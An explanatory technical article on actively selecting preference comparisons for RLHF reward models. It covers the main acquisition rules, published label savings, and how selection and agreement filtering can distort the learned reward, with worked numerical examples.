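# Correcting distortions in reward models trained on actively selected preference data

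## How comparisons are chosen for training a reward model

Developers usually finish training AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of AI responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response to any prompt. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that score well. Because the reward model replaces the human judges for much of the remaining training, its mistakes about their preferences tend to end up in the assistant.

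Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In medical assistance, for example, each label may need an expert (Zhao and Jun, 2026, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*). So instead of labelling a random sample, developers often let an algorithm pick the comparisons the reward model should learn the most from. Statisticians have long studied this kind of selection as optimal experimental design, and machine-learning researchers call it active learning.

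### From a comparison to a score

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records this preference as a single bit, which doesn't show how strongly the user preferred the answer or whether its accuracy or its careful tone decided the choice.

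Most reward models turn such bits into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2.0 and the Zuma answer at 1.0. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person picks Ramaphosa is 73%. The training loss for this comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, here $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. Had the user picked Zuma, the loss would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the total over all $n$ labelled comparisons, where $y_i^+$ is the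 preferred response and $y_i^-$ the other:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Adding 10 to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so a kind of comparison that appears twice as often counts twice as much. To build the function $r$, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

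### Choosing from a pool

Active selection starts from a pool, meaning the unlabelled prompts or comparisons that the developer could send to labellers. An acquisition rule decides which of them go next. The procedure is a loop:

1. Score every item in the pool with the current reward model and the acquisition rule.
2. Choose the items with the highest informativeness, the rule's estimate of how much a label would teach the model.
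3. Collect labels for them.
4. Retrain the reward model on everything labelled so far, and start again.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) began each round with 500 random prompts and ten responses to each. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so there were 22,500 possible comparisons. The selection rule picked between 125 and 1,000 of them for labelling, which left at least 95% unlabelled in every round.

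Selection can act on prompts, response pairs or annotators. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) selected only response pairs and listed prompt selection as future work. For each prompt, they sampled sixteen responses and sent one of the 120 possible pairs to a judge, so every prompt yielded one comparison and selection did not change the mix of prompts. When a rule ranks pairs from many prompts in a single list, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments, some prompts can supply several comparisons and others none.

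Choosing annotators requires a model of how people differ. Liu and colleagues describe a common one, in which annotator $j$ has reliability $\beta_j$ and prefers $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(\beta_j[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)])$. The annotator's choices follow the shared scores $r$ closely when $\beta_j$ is high and are nearly random when it is close to zero. The selection rule then looks for the best combination of comparison and annotator. Many versions hold $\beta_j$ fixed across topics, although the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly.

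### The main acquisition rules

The simplest rule picks the comparisons whose outcomes are most uncertain under the current model. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins, the rule maximises the entropy $-\hat p\log\hat p-(1-\hat p)\log(1-\hat p)$, which peaks at $\hat p=0.5$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is equivalent to picking the smallest margin, the absolute difference between the two predicted scores. The rule's weakness is that the model may predict 0.5 either because it has not learned enough or because people are evenly split, and more labels resolve the uncertainty only in the first case.

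Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) tries to tell these apart. It needs many plausible reward models instead of one, either draws from a Bayesian posterior or an ensemble of separately trained networks. With $\theta$ for the parameters of one such model, $D$ for the labels so far and $H$ for entropy, the score of a comparison $q$ is

$$H(y \mid q, D) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid q, \theta)\big].$$

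The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every plausible model predicts 0.5, both terms equal one bit and the score is zero. If half of them predict 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but each model is nearly certain, so the score is about 0.71 bits. According to the slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the aim is for the model to be uncertain while the human can still answer clearly.

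Those plausible models are hard to obtain for large networks. Working on simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik (2026) sample the models from a low-dimensional subspace of the network's parameters to avoid training a whole ensemble (*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*). A related rule, often called infomax, takes less computation than BALD and picks the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the ensemble. Asghari and colleagues used infomax with 100 small networks on top of a shared language model.

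D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, accounts for what earlier labels already cover. Let $x$ now stand for the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and suppose the score is linear in those features. Each comparison contributes Fisher information $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, a matrix that measures how precisely its label lets us estimate the model's weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 for the 73% example above and 0.05 when the scores differ by 3. D-optimal design picks the batch whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant. Adding one comparison raises the log-determinant by $\log(1+p(1-p)\,x^\top\Sigma x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the current covariance of the weights. Since $\Sigma$ shrinks in directions that earlier labels have covered, near-duplicates add little and the rule favors more varied comparisons.

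Shen and colleagues applied it to the last layer of a neural reward model and compared eight rules for choosing comparisons, using three language models and two datasets. D-optimal design and a variant that takes past labels into account gave the best and most consistent results.

Zhao and Jun object that classical designs use labels on comparisons whose winner is already known. Suppose the confidence interval for one score difference runs from 2 to 6, and for another from −0.3 to 0.5. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so its winner is known. Their greedy rule subtracts the absolute predicted difference from half the interval's width, giving −2 for the first comparison and 0.3 for the second, so it selects the second for labeling. In a constructed case with $d$ independent comparisons, one of them a near-tie of size $\epsilon$, their bound on the labels needed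 grows roughly as $d+1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $d/\epsilon^2$ for a rule that considers only interval width. The proof assumes that some reward function in the model's class reproduces the true preference probabilities. It also covers only identifying the right winner, whereas reinforcement learning may use the size of the scores too.

Thompson sampling instead aims to find the best responses. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested a double version, which draws one plausible reward model at random and takes its top-scoring response, then draws another model and takes its top-scoring response, redrawing if the two responses are the same. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best available. With 100 candidate responses per prompt and simulated judgments, double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer queries than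 random pairs. It also beat infomax, which can waste labels refining the score of a response already known to be poor.

The last family of rules selects pairs with large predicted gaps in quality, nearly the opposite of the entropy rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduced two such rules. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the best response under one random draw and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the first response's upper confidence bound and the second's lower bound. The reasoning is that a clear contrast gives a language model a less noisy training signal than a choice between two strong answers.

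### What selection saves

According to the Stanford slides, well-chosen comparisons can cut annotation costs by 80%. In published experiments, the savings range from more than 80% to none.

Melikidze and colleagues generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models from 12 families, chose one pair per prompt and had a large language model judge the quality of the responses. They used each resulting dataset both to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the gain over the starting model for some of their rules for choosing pairs. They treat differences of at least 0.008 in the middle column and 0.02 in the right-hand column as significant.

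| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones, hence the paper's headline figure of one sixth of the data. Active selection reduced the data needed for reward models much less. They needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, and random pairs worked reasonably well. The method in the bottom row, which always pairs the same large and small model and assumes the large one's response is better, produced the best fine-tuned model in the table but by a wide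 margin the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the method's narrow range of responses.

In the table, double Thompson sampling also trained a worse reward model than random pairs did, which seems to contradict Dwaracherla and colleagues. But the tests differ. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model to pick the top response out of many, which requires accuracy only among the best responses, while a general benchmark also penalises errors among worse ones.

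Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in labels. Their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional pipeline trained on 200,000. They also project a thousandfold gain for a million labels, but they extrapolated that figure from fitted curves. Selection explains only part of the reduction, because their method also kept updating the language model as labels arrived, and that change alone brought a large improvement. Like Dwaracherla and colleagues, they simulated their labels by drawing from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so neither experiment tests what happens when people's choices do not follow that model.

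*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) isolates the effect of selection by giving active and random selection the same number of labels and training steps. Both were tested in online DPO, with fresh responses from the model in training. The active method first kept the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. On harmlessness prompts with GPT-5-mini as judge, a small Qwen model beat its starting version 85% of the time after random selection and 66% after active selection. With a different judge, the figures were 61% for random and 62% for active. Each cycle of active selection took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random.

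Active selection did help in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness prompts with a safety-focused reward model as judge, it lost an average of 9.6 points of general benchmark accuracy under random selection and none under active selection. The standard deviation over three runs was 15.9 points, so the benefit looks like protection against an occasional collapse. Oh and colleagues tested one active selection rule on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

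The two 2026 papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since infomax and double Thompson sampling also lost to random pairs for fine-tuning in the table above. But DRTS and DeltaUCB did very well, while the rule in Oh and colleagues' experiments, which also ends by seeking large gaps, did not. The difference may come from the candidate responses. Thirty models of very different sizes produce responses of very different quality, so a rule can find pairs much better than random ones. Responses from a single model probably differ less in quality, so that a random pair is not much worse than the best pair. Oh and colleagues instead argue that fresh responses from the model in training are already varied and informative enough for random pairs to teach it well, and that strong pretraining leaves little for selection to improve. Their rule also dropped whole prompts, whereas Melikidze and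 colleagues kept every one, and it measured gaps without estimating uncertainty. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

An acquisition rule produces a labelled set that differs from the pool by design. The entropy rule fills the set with near-ties, the gap-seeking rules fill it with mismatches, and a rule that ranks prompts can leave out some kinds of prompt altogether. The pool is also only a stand-in for the target population, meaning the prompts, response pairs and people whose preferences the developer wants the reward model to represent. The standard reward-model loss weights every labelled comparison equally, as if the set were a fair sample, whereas a pollster who had deliberately over-sampled undecided voters would reweight the answers before publishing them. Under some conditions, this equal weighting changes the reward the model learns.

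## When selection changes the learned reward

Suppose every comparison in a pool is between a more direct answer and a more cautious one. On everyday prompts, which make up 90% of the pool, people prefer the direct answer 80% of the time. On the other 10%, which are contested prompts such as questions about abortion, they prefer it only 30% of the time. These made-up numbers are enough to show when an acquisition rule changes the learned reward and when it doesn't.

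### Choosing the target population

The developer first has to choose the target population, and data alone can't determine that choice. The pool itself is convenient, and across it the direct answer wins $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=0.75$, or 75% of comparisons. But pools often come from old logs or public datasets, and people may ask the finished assistant different things. If contested prompts make up 20% of deployment traffic, the figure falls to 70%. Both targets count prompts, so people who write more have more influence. Suppose the contested prompts in the pool come from 30% of the users, who write rarely and only about contested topics. If every user has equal weight, the direct answer wins 65% of comparisons.

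A developer can also deliberately weight prompts differently from how often they occur. Requests for help making a poison may be one prompt in a hundred thousand, but the developer will still want the reward model to handle them correctly, so the target gives them far more than their natural share. Weighting contested prompts this way, so that the two kinds count equally, gives 55%.

Whether a preference dataset is biased therefore depends on the target. A half-and-half sample badly misrepresents the pool, but it is representative if the developer has decided that both kinds of prompt matter equally. From here on, the target is the pool.

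### Three meanings of bias

The word "bias" covers several different problems here, and a dataset can have one without the others.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, use it for a wrong estimate of average loss. They distinguish the average over the whole population, the average over the $N$ items in the pool, and the average over the $M$ items that someone has labelled. Writing $\ell_n$ for the loss on item $n$ and $i_1,\dots,i_M$ for the labelled items, the last two are

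$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n,\qquad \tilde R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_{i_m}.$$

$\tilde R$ equals $\hat R$ on average if the labelled items are a random draw from the pool, but generally not if an acquisition rule picked them. For example, a reward model might have a single weight $w$ for directness, shared by all prompts, so that it predicts a win for the direct answer with probability $\sigma(w)$. At $w=1.10$, that probability is 75%. The average loss is then 0.51 on everyday prompts, 1.06 on contested ones and 0.56 over the pool, but a sample split evenly between the two kinds of prompt gives 0.78. Overestimates like this are typical because active learning picks items that are harder than average, according to Farquhar's thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022). The error appears even when the developer uses the sample only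 to test a finished model.

Selection can also make the learned reward wrong, meaning that training on unlimited labels from the selected distribution would produce different score differences than training on unlimited labels from the target population. A distorted loss doesn't always have this effect, since selection can raise the average loss without moving the point where it is lowest. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish both problems from overfitting, where a model fits its own training labels better than new ones, which also happens under random sampling.

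People also use "bias" to mean unfair treatment of a group. A one-weight model trained on a large random sample of the pool has a correct loss estimate and the correct reward for its target. It still scores the direct answer higher on every contested prompt, where 70% of people want the other answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that an assistant tuned to average preferences may serve some subgroups badly. Labelling more contested prompts would help the people who write them, but it would make the reward wrong for the pool as a whole. Whether that trade is worthwhile again depends on the target.

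### The case that selection is harmless

There is a serious argument that a developer can ignore selection altogether. It has three premises:

1. Once we know everything on record about an item, its chance of selection does not depend on its label.
2. Some reward function in the model's class reproduces the true preference probabilities.
3. Every comparison that matters has a non-zero chance of selection.

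If all three hold, then with enough labels the reward model reaches the right scores, however lopsided the sample. To see why, write down the probability of everything that happened during labelling. Let $q_t$ be the comparison selected in round $t$, $y_t$ its label, $D_{t-1}$ all labels collected before that round, and $\theta$ the parameters of a candidate reward model. The probability of the full record is

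$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} s(q_t\mid D_{t-1})\;P_\theta(y_t\mid q_t),$$

where $s$ is the acquisition rule's probability of choosing $q_t$. The rule may use earlier labels, and even a reward model trained on them, but all of that is already in $D_{t-1}$. So $s$ does not contain $\theta$. It multiplies the likelihood of every candidate reward model by the same number, and it drops out when we compare them.

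Farquhar's thesis recounts that David MacKay used this reasoning in 1992 to dismiss the sampling bias of active learning. MacKay appealed to the likelihood principle, which holds that, given a statistical model, the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data, regardless of how the data were gathered. Statisticians call this kind of selection ignorable. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the usual Bayesian conditions as separate parameters for selection and outcomes, and a prior that treats those parameters as independent. *Coping with Selection Effects* (2019), a primer on regression with truncated data, adds that selection must not depend on anything unobserved.

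The algebra is correct, and it also covers rules that choose new comparisons based on the latest batch of labels. But it shows only that the learned reward needs no correction. A population-level quantity, such as the share of comparisons across the pool that the direct answer wins, still needs one even when selection uses only recorded inputs. *Overcoming Selection Bias* makes the same point about estimating how common an infection is.

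The first premise, that selection depends only on what is on record, seems safe because an acquisition rule runs before the label exists. But the reward model has to use the record too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a population of medical experts and untrained users who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. Expertise therefore affects both which prompts enter the data and which answers win. A rule that favours niche medical prompts would collect mostly expert judgments, and a reward model that doesn't account for the judge's expertise would learn to reward the jargon itself. Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes the link between expertise and prompts. Otherwise, the reward model needs the user's expertise as an input.

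Many acquisition rules take only the top-scoring items, so the rest of the pool has zero probability of being selected in that round. The corrections proposed by Farquhar and colleagues require a non-zero probability for every item. The requirement for learning a reward is somewhat weaker, because a correct model can predict comparisons that nobody labelled. If A scores 1.0 above B and B scores 0.5 above C, the Bradley-Terry model puts A 1.5 above C and gives it an 82% chance of winning, even if nobody compared the two. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) illustrates this with a well-specified model that predicts sensibly in regions the biased sample left out. But the model still needs at least one labelled comparison that is relevant to the prediction. If it has a separate weight for contested prompts and no contested prompt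 is ever labelled, only the starting value or the regularisation determines that weight.

All the selection criteria in MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* assume a correct hypothesis space, which the abstract says "may prove to be their main weakness". This assumption fails when no reward function in the model class reproduces the true preference probabilities, in which case the model is misspecified.

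Preference data can violate the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions no matter how large the reward network is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways this happens. Preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators can also want different things. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that such differences between annotators can produce cycles. Suppose three equally common kinds of people score three responses as follows.

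| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each person has a consistent ranking. But two of the three prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so no set of scores can match all three majority preferences.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for this. The test adds up the log odds of each comparison, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, around any closed loop of responses. Bradley-Terry scores exist exactly when every such sum is zero. In the circle above, each log odds is $\ln 2$, so the sum is 2.08. Uneven attention causes the same failure even when all annotators agree. Suppose the true score differences are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and −2 from C back to A. If annotators read every pair equally carelessly, all three log odds shrink by the same factor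 and the sum stays at zero. If they skim only the long comparison between C and A, its log odds may shrink to −1, and the sum becomes 1.

Passing the test does not guarantee a good reward either, because the second premise is about reproducing the choices people made. As *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out, a habitual preference for short answers or familiar formats fits Bradley-Terry scores perfectly, but it may still reverse what people would choose if they thought about it.

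One reply is to make the reward model flexible enough to represent the true preferences. This would fix a shortage of features, but a Bradley-Terry model still couldn't represent cyclic preferences. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) identifies another problem with flexible models. The ignorability argument assumes that the parameters governing selection and outcomes are independent in the prior. With many parameters, this implies a strong prior belief that selection bias is close to zero, and the resulting estimates can be badly off. The paper recommends that Bayesians reject the assumption by default. Its cases come from causal inference and missing data, so they bear only indirectly on reward models. Still, independence is an odd assumption for acquisition rules, since most of them choose data using predicted scores.

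### What a misspecified model learns

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley-Terry training aims at when the true preferences may not fit. They define the comparison distribution $\tilde P$, which records how often each pair of responses appears in the data for each prompt, regardless of which one won. Their Theorem 5.2 rewrites the expected training loss as

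$$L(r)=C+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\hat p_r\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the true probability that $y$ beats $y'$, $\hat p_r$ is the model's prediction, and $C$ and $Z>0$ do not depend on the reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=p\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p},$$

is zero when the prediction is right and grows as it gets worse.

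Training therefore minimises a weighted average of errors, and the comparisons in the labelled set determine the weights. If some reward function in the class gets every probability right, its error is zero on every comparison, so the weights don't matter. This is the harmless case again, which Pukdee and colleagues prove only for comparisons that occur in the data. If no reward function in the class gets every probability right, some errors must remain, and training leaves them where comparisons are rare.

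In the everyday/contested example the calculation takes two lines. Let $c$ be the share of contested prompts among the labelled comparisons. The one-weight model minimises

$$(1-c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(0.8\,\|\,\sigma(w)\big)+c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(0.3\,\|\,\sigma(w)\big).$$

The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\sigma(w))$ with respect to $w$ is $\sigma(w)-p$, so at the minimum

$$\sigma(w)=0.8(1-c)+0.3c=0.8-0.5c.$$

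The model matches the direct answer's average win rate in the labelled set, whatever that set happens to contain.

| Labelled set | Contested share | Direct answer's win rate | Fitted weight | Average loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Half and half | 50% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Mostly contested | 80% | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.81 |

When half the labels come from contested prompts, the reward model still favors directness, but only slightly. Above 60%, it favors caution instead. At 80%, training against it makes the assistant cautious on everyday prompts, where four in five people want a direct answer, and its loss on the pool is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning a probability of 0.5 to every comparison. The labels in all three sets accurately reflect annotators' preferences, so collecting more under the same rule only makes the estimate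 of the wrong weight more precise.

This small model makes the same prediction for every prompt, so it can't be used to pick out the contested ones. The selection could instead come from an ensemble of larger networks. If the ensemble had learned both win rates, its predictions would have an entropy of 0.88 bits for a contested comparison and 0.72 bits for an everyday one, so the entropy rule would choose the contested comparisons.

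Munos and colleagues derive a general version of this result differently. They assume unlimited data and draw both responses to a prompt from the same distribution $\pi$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero, they find that the best Bradley-Terry reward gives every response the correct average win rate against responses drawn from $\pi$. The reward can still be wrong about particular pairs of responses, as long as the errors cancel in that average. If it is wrong about $y$ against $y'$, making $y'$ more common gives that error more weight, so the errors no longer cancel and the scores have to change. In Theorem 2, they prove that the best reward depends on the sampling distribution whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot capture the preferences perfectly. They show that some change of distribution changes the reward, but not that every change does, or by how much.

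For the three people in the earlier table, the pair of responses that the acquisition rule skips determines which response an assistant learns to give, even though the people stay the same. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the responses get equal scores by symmetry. If the rule skips the pair of responses 3 and 1, the remaining labels put response 1 above response 2 by $\ln 2\approx0.69$, and response 2 above response 3 by the same amount. The model then predicts that response 1 beats response 3 80% of the time, when it actually wins 33% of the time. Response 2 would score highest if the rule skipped responses 1 and 2 instead, and response 3 would score highest if it skipped 2 and 3.

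Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which reads both responses together and predicts the winner directly. It can represent circular preferences, and they say it is essentially independent of the distribution of responses. That independence holds if the preference model is flexible enough to predict each pair correctly. A preference model with one shared number for directness would give exactly the results in the everyday/contested table.

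### A model that can tell the prompts apart

If the reward model has separate weights for everyday and contested prompts, it can match both win rates. In all three labelled sets, the weights settle at $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ for everyday prompts and $\ln(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$ for contested ones. Selection then affects only how precisely the model estimates each weight, and a rule that takes more contested prompts might even help, since they are scarce in the pool.

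*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs* shows this contrast using predictions from four fitted models. Biased sampling did not worsen the well-specified model's predictions on unseen data, but it did worsen the misspecified model's.

Most real cases probably lie in between, where the model can partly tell the prompts apart. Suppose the reward model sees only a flag that marks prompts as contested and is right 80% of the time for both contested and everyday prompts. It fits one weight for flagged prompts and one for the rest. In a random sample, only 31% of flagged prompts are really contested, because everyday prompts are so common. The direct answer wins 65% of the flagged comparisons, which gives a weight of 0.60. Now suppose someone who knows the true types selects equal numbers of contested and everyday prompts for labeling. Of the flagged prompts, 80%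 are now contested, the win rate falls to 40%, and the weight becomes −0.41. The half-and-half sample therefore flips the sign for flagged prompts, which it never did under the simpler model.

The distortion comes from selecting on information that the reward model doesn't receive. If the acquisition rule used only the flag, the mix of true types among flagged prompts would stay at 31% and the weight at 0.60, however many flagged prompts it selected for labeling. Avoiding the distortion in practice means giving the reward model every input that the acquisition rule used, where possible. A neural reward model takes the whole prompt as input, so in principle it already has the information, but it may not learn to use it from limited labels.

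### Selection that depends on the label

The selection discussed so far happens before labeling, but developers also discard labels afterwards, often because annotators disagreed. In a typical case, while building a benchmark for reward models that handle several kinds of media, *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of the samples because annotators could not agree on the preferred output. This is defensible for a benchmark with explicit criteria, since an item with no agreed answer makes a poor test question. But filtering training data the same way changes the preferences that the reward model learns from.

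Selection is non-ignorable when it depends on the label even after we take into account everything recorded about the item. An agreement filter fits this definition, and its effect is easy to derive. Suppose two randomly chosen annotators judge each comparison independently, and the developer keeps it only if they agree. If the direct answer wins with probability $p$, both choose it with probability $p^2$ and both reject it with probability $(1-p)^2$. Among the comparisons that survive, the log odds are

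$$\ln\frac{p^2}{(1-p)^2}=2\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

twice the true value. With $k$ annotators and a rule of unanimity, they are $k$ times the true value.

After filtering, the direct answer wins 94% of comparisons on everyday prompts instead of 80%, and 16% on contested prompts instead of 30%. The two-weight model, which none of the earlier samples distorted, now learns weights of 2.77 and −1.69 instead of the true 1.39 and −0.85. Adding capacity doesn't help, because the model already fits the remaining labels correctly. The filter also changes the mix of prompts, keeping 68% of everyday comparisons and 58% of contested ones, because people disagree more on contested prompts.

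If the developer filters all comparisons in the same way, the learned reward still ranks responses correctly, but its scale is wrong. Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty. The developer can correct this by dividing the scores by two. Uneven filtering does more damage. Suppose A truly scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above C, so A should score 2 above C. If the developer filters only the comparisons between A and C, perhaps because they come from a different dataset, their log odds become 4, while the other two differences still add up to 2. No set of scores can fit all three. The filter has made a well-specified model misspecified, so everything in the previous part about the mix of comparisons applies to it.

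Filters that drop comparisons on which annotators disagree remove the evidence that people's preferences are split. The usual defence is that disagreement is noise, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories and found that most cases came from things like underspecified tasks and differences over response style. For example, if one annotator likes a bulleted list and another doesn't, both are answering correctly.

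Filters can also compare labels with the reward model's predictions instead of with other annotators' labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained their reward models on a curated 26 million. One stage of their pipeline selects new pairs that resemble those the current reward model gets wrong. In the later, fully automatic stage, a pair keeps its label without further checks if the reward model is confident enough in that label, so whether a pair survives depends partly on whether its label matches the model's existing predictions.

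A simpler filter shows how selection can reverse a preference. Suppose the current reward model favours the direct answer on every prompt, and the filter keeps all labels that agree with the model but only a quarter of those that disagree. The odds in favour of the direct answer go up fourfold on every kind of prompt. On contested prompts they rise from 0.3:0.7 to 0.3:0.175, so the direct answer appears to win 63% of the time instead of 30%. A model with a separate weight for these prompts learns log-odds of 0.54 instead of the true −0.85. The retrained model will then favour the direct answer more strongly when it filters the next batch.

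Liu, Zeng and colleagues have evidence that curation helps. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used, and based on their ablations, they attribute this to the quality of the data as well as its quantity. Many labels in public datasets are mistakes, and filtering them out improves the reward. But honest minority judgments also contradict the model, so the filter can remove them too, and an average benchmark score doesn't show how many it removed.

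Sometimes a judge's ranking decides which comparisons exist at all. In best-of-$N$ data, a judge picks the best of $N$ responses and the developer pairs it with a rejected one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), also by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, asks what reward such pairs teach. In the cleanest version the rejected response is a fresh random draw from the same source. The learned score is then the logarithm of how much more often a response appears as a winner than as an ordinary draw. For a response that beats a fraction $u$ of the source's output, with many possible responses, this is approximately

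$$r(u)=(N-1)\ln u+\text{constant}.$$

The learned reward ranks responses correctly, but the gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median grows from 0.59 when $N=2$ to 4.1 when $N=8$, although nobody's preferences have changed. The gaps also depend on the source of the responses, since adding many mediocre responses that fall between two others pushes the scores of those two further apart. In the more common versions, where the rejected response comes from the same batch of $N$, the Bradley-Terry model no longer fits exactly, though the learned score differences approach those of the clean version as $N$ grows.

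Weights based on recorded inputs cannot undo selection on the label. They can restore the right number of contested prompts, but the surviving labels on those prompts would still be a biased sample. Unlike a pollster, who never learns what the people who hung up would have said, a developer who filters for agreement has already paid for the labels on both sides. Keeping all of them and training on the actual split avoids the problem. This isn't possible when an annotator skips a comparison because it is too close or too unpleasant to judge, since then there is no label to keep.

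## Which prompts, users and value judgments are over-represented

An acquisition rule selects data to label using numbers such as predicted win probabilities and feature vectors, usually without information about who wrote a prompt or whether it raises a moral question. The rule can still over-represent particular kinds of prompts, people and value judgments in the labelled set, because the numbers differ between them.

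### Near-ties and trade-offs

D-optimal design selects comparisons for their Fisher information, which is $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ for a comparison with predicted win rate $p$ and feature difference $x$. For a fixed $x$, the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.9, so one near-tie provides as much information as nearly three comparisons with a 90% favourite. Shen and colleagues liken a lopsided comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about how good either player is.

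Small differences in how informative prompts are can lead to extreme differences in how often they are selected. In the earlier example, the factor is 0.16 for everyday prompts and 0.21 for contested ones. If a developer drew comparisons with probability proportional to this factor, contested prompts would make up 13% of the labels instead of 10%. A rule that takes the highest scores would select only contested prompts until they ran out.

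The feature difference $x$ also matters, and it can outweigh $p(1-p)$ because it is squared. Comparing two identical responses provides no information because $x$ is zero, even though their predicted win rate is exactly 50%. If the reward model has a single feature, the contribution is largest when the scores differ by 2.4, a predicted win rate of 92%.

When a reward model uses several features, two responses can differ a lot and still get the same score. Suppose the model scores accuracy and brevity, each with weight 1. If one response is better by 2 on both, its predicted win rate is 98%, and the total information $p(1-p)\lVert x\rVert^2$ is 0.14. If it is better by 2 on accuracy but worse by 2 on brevity, the scores tie and the total is 2.0, fourteen times as much. D-optimal design therefore tends to pick trade-offs, where each response is better on something people care about.

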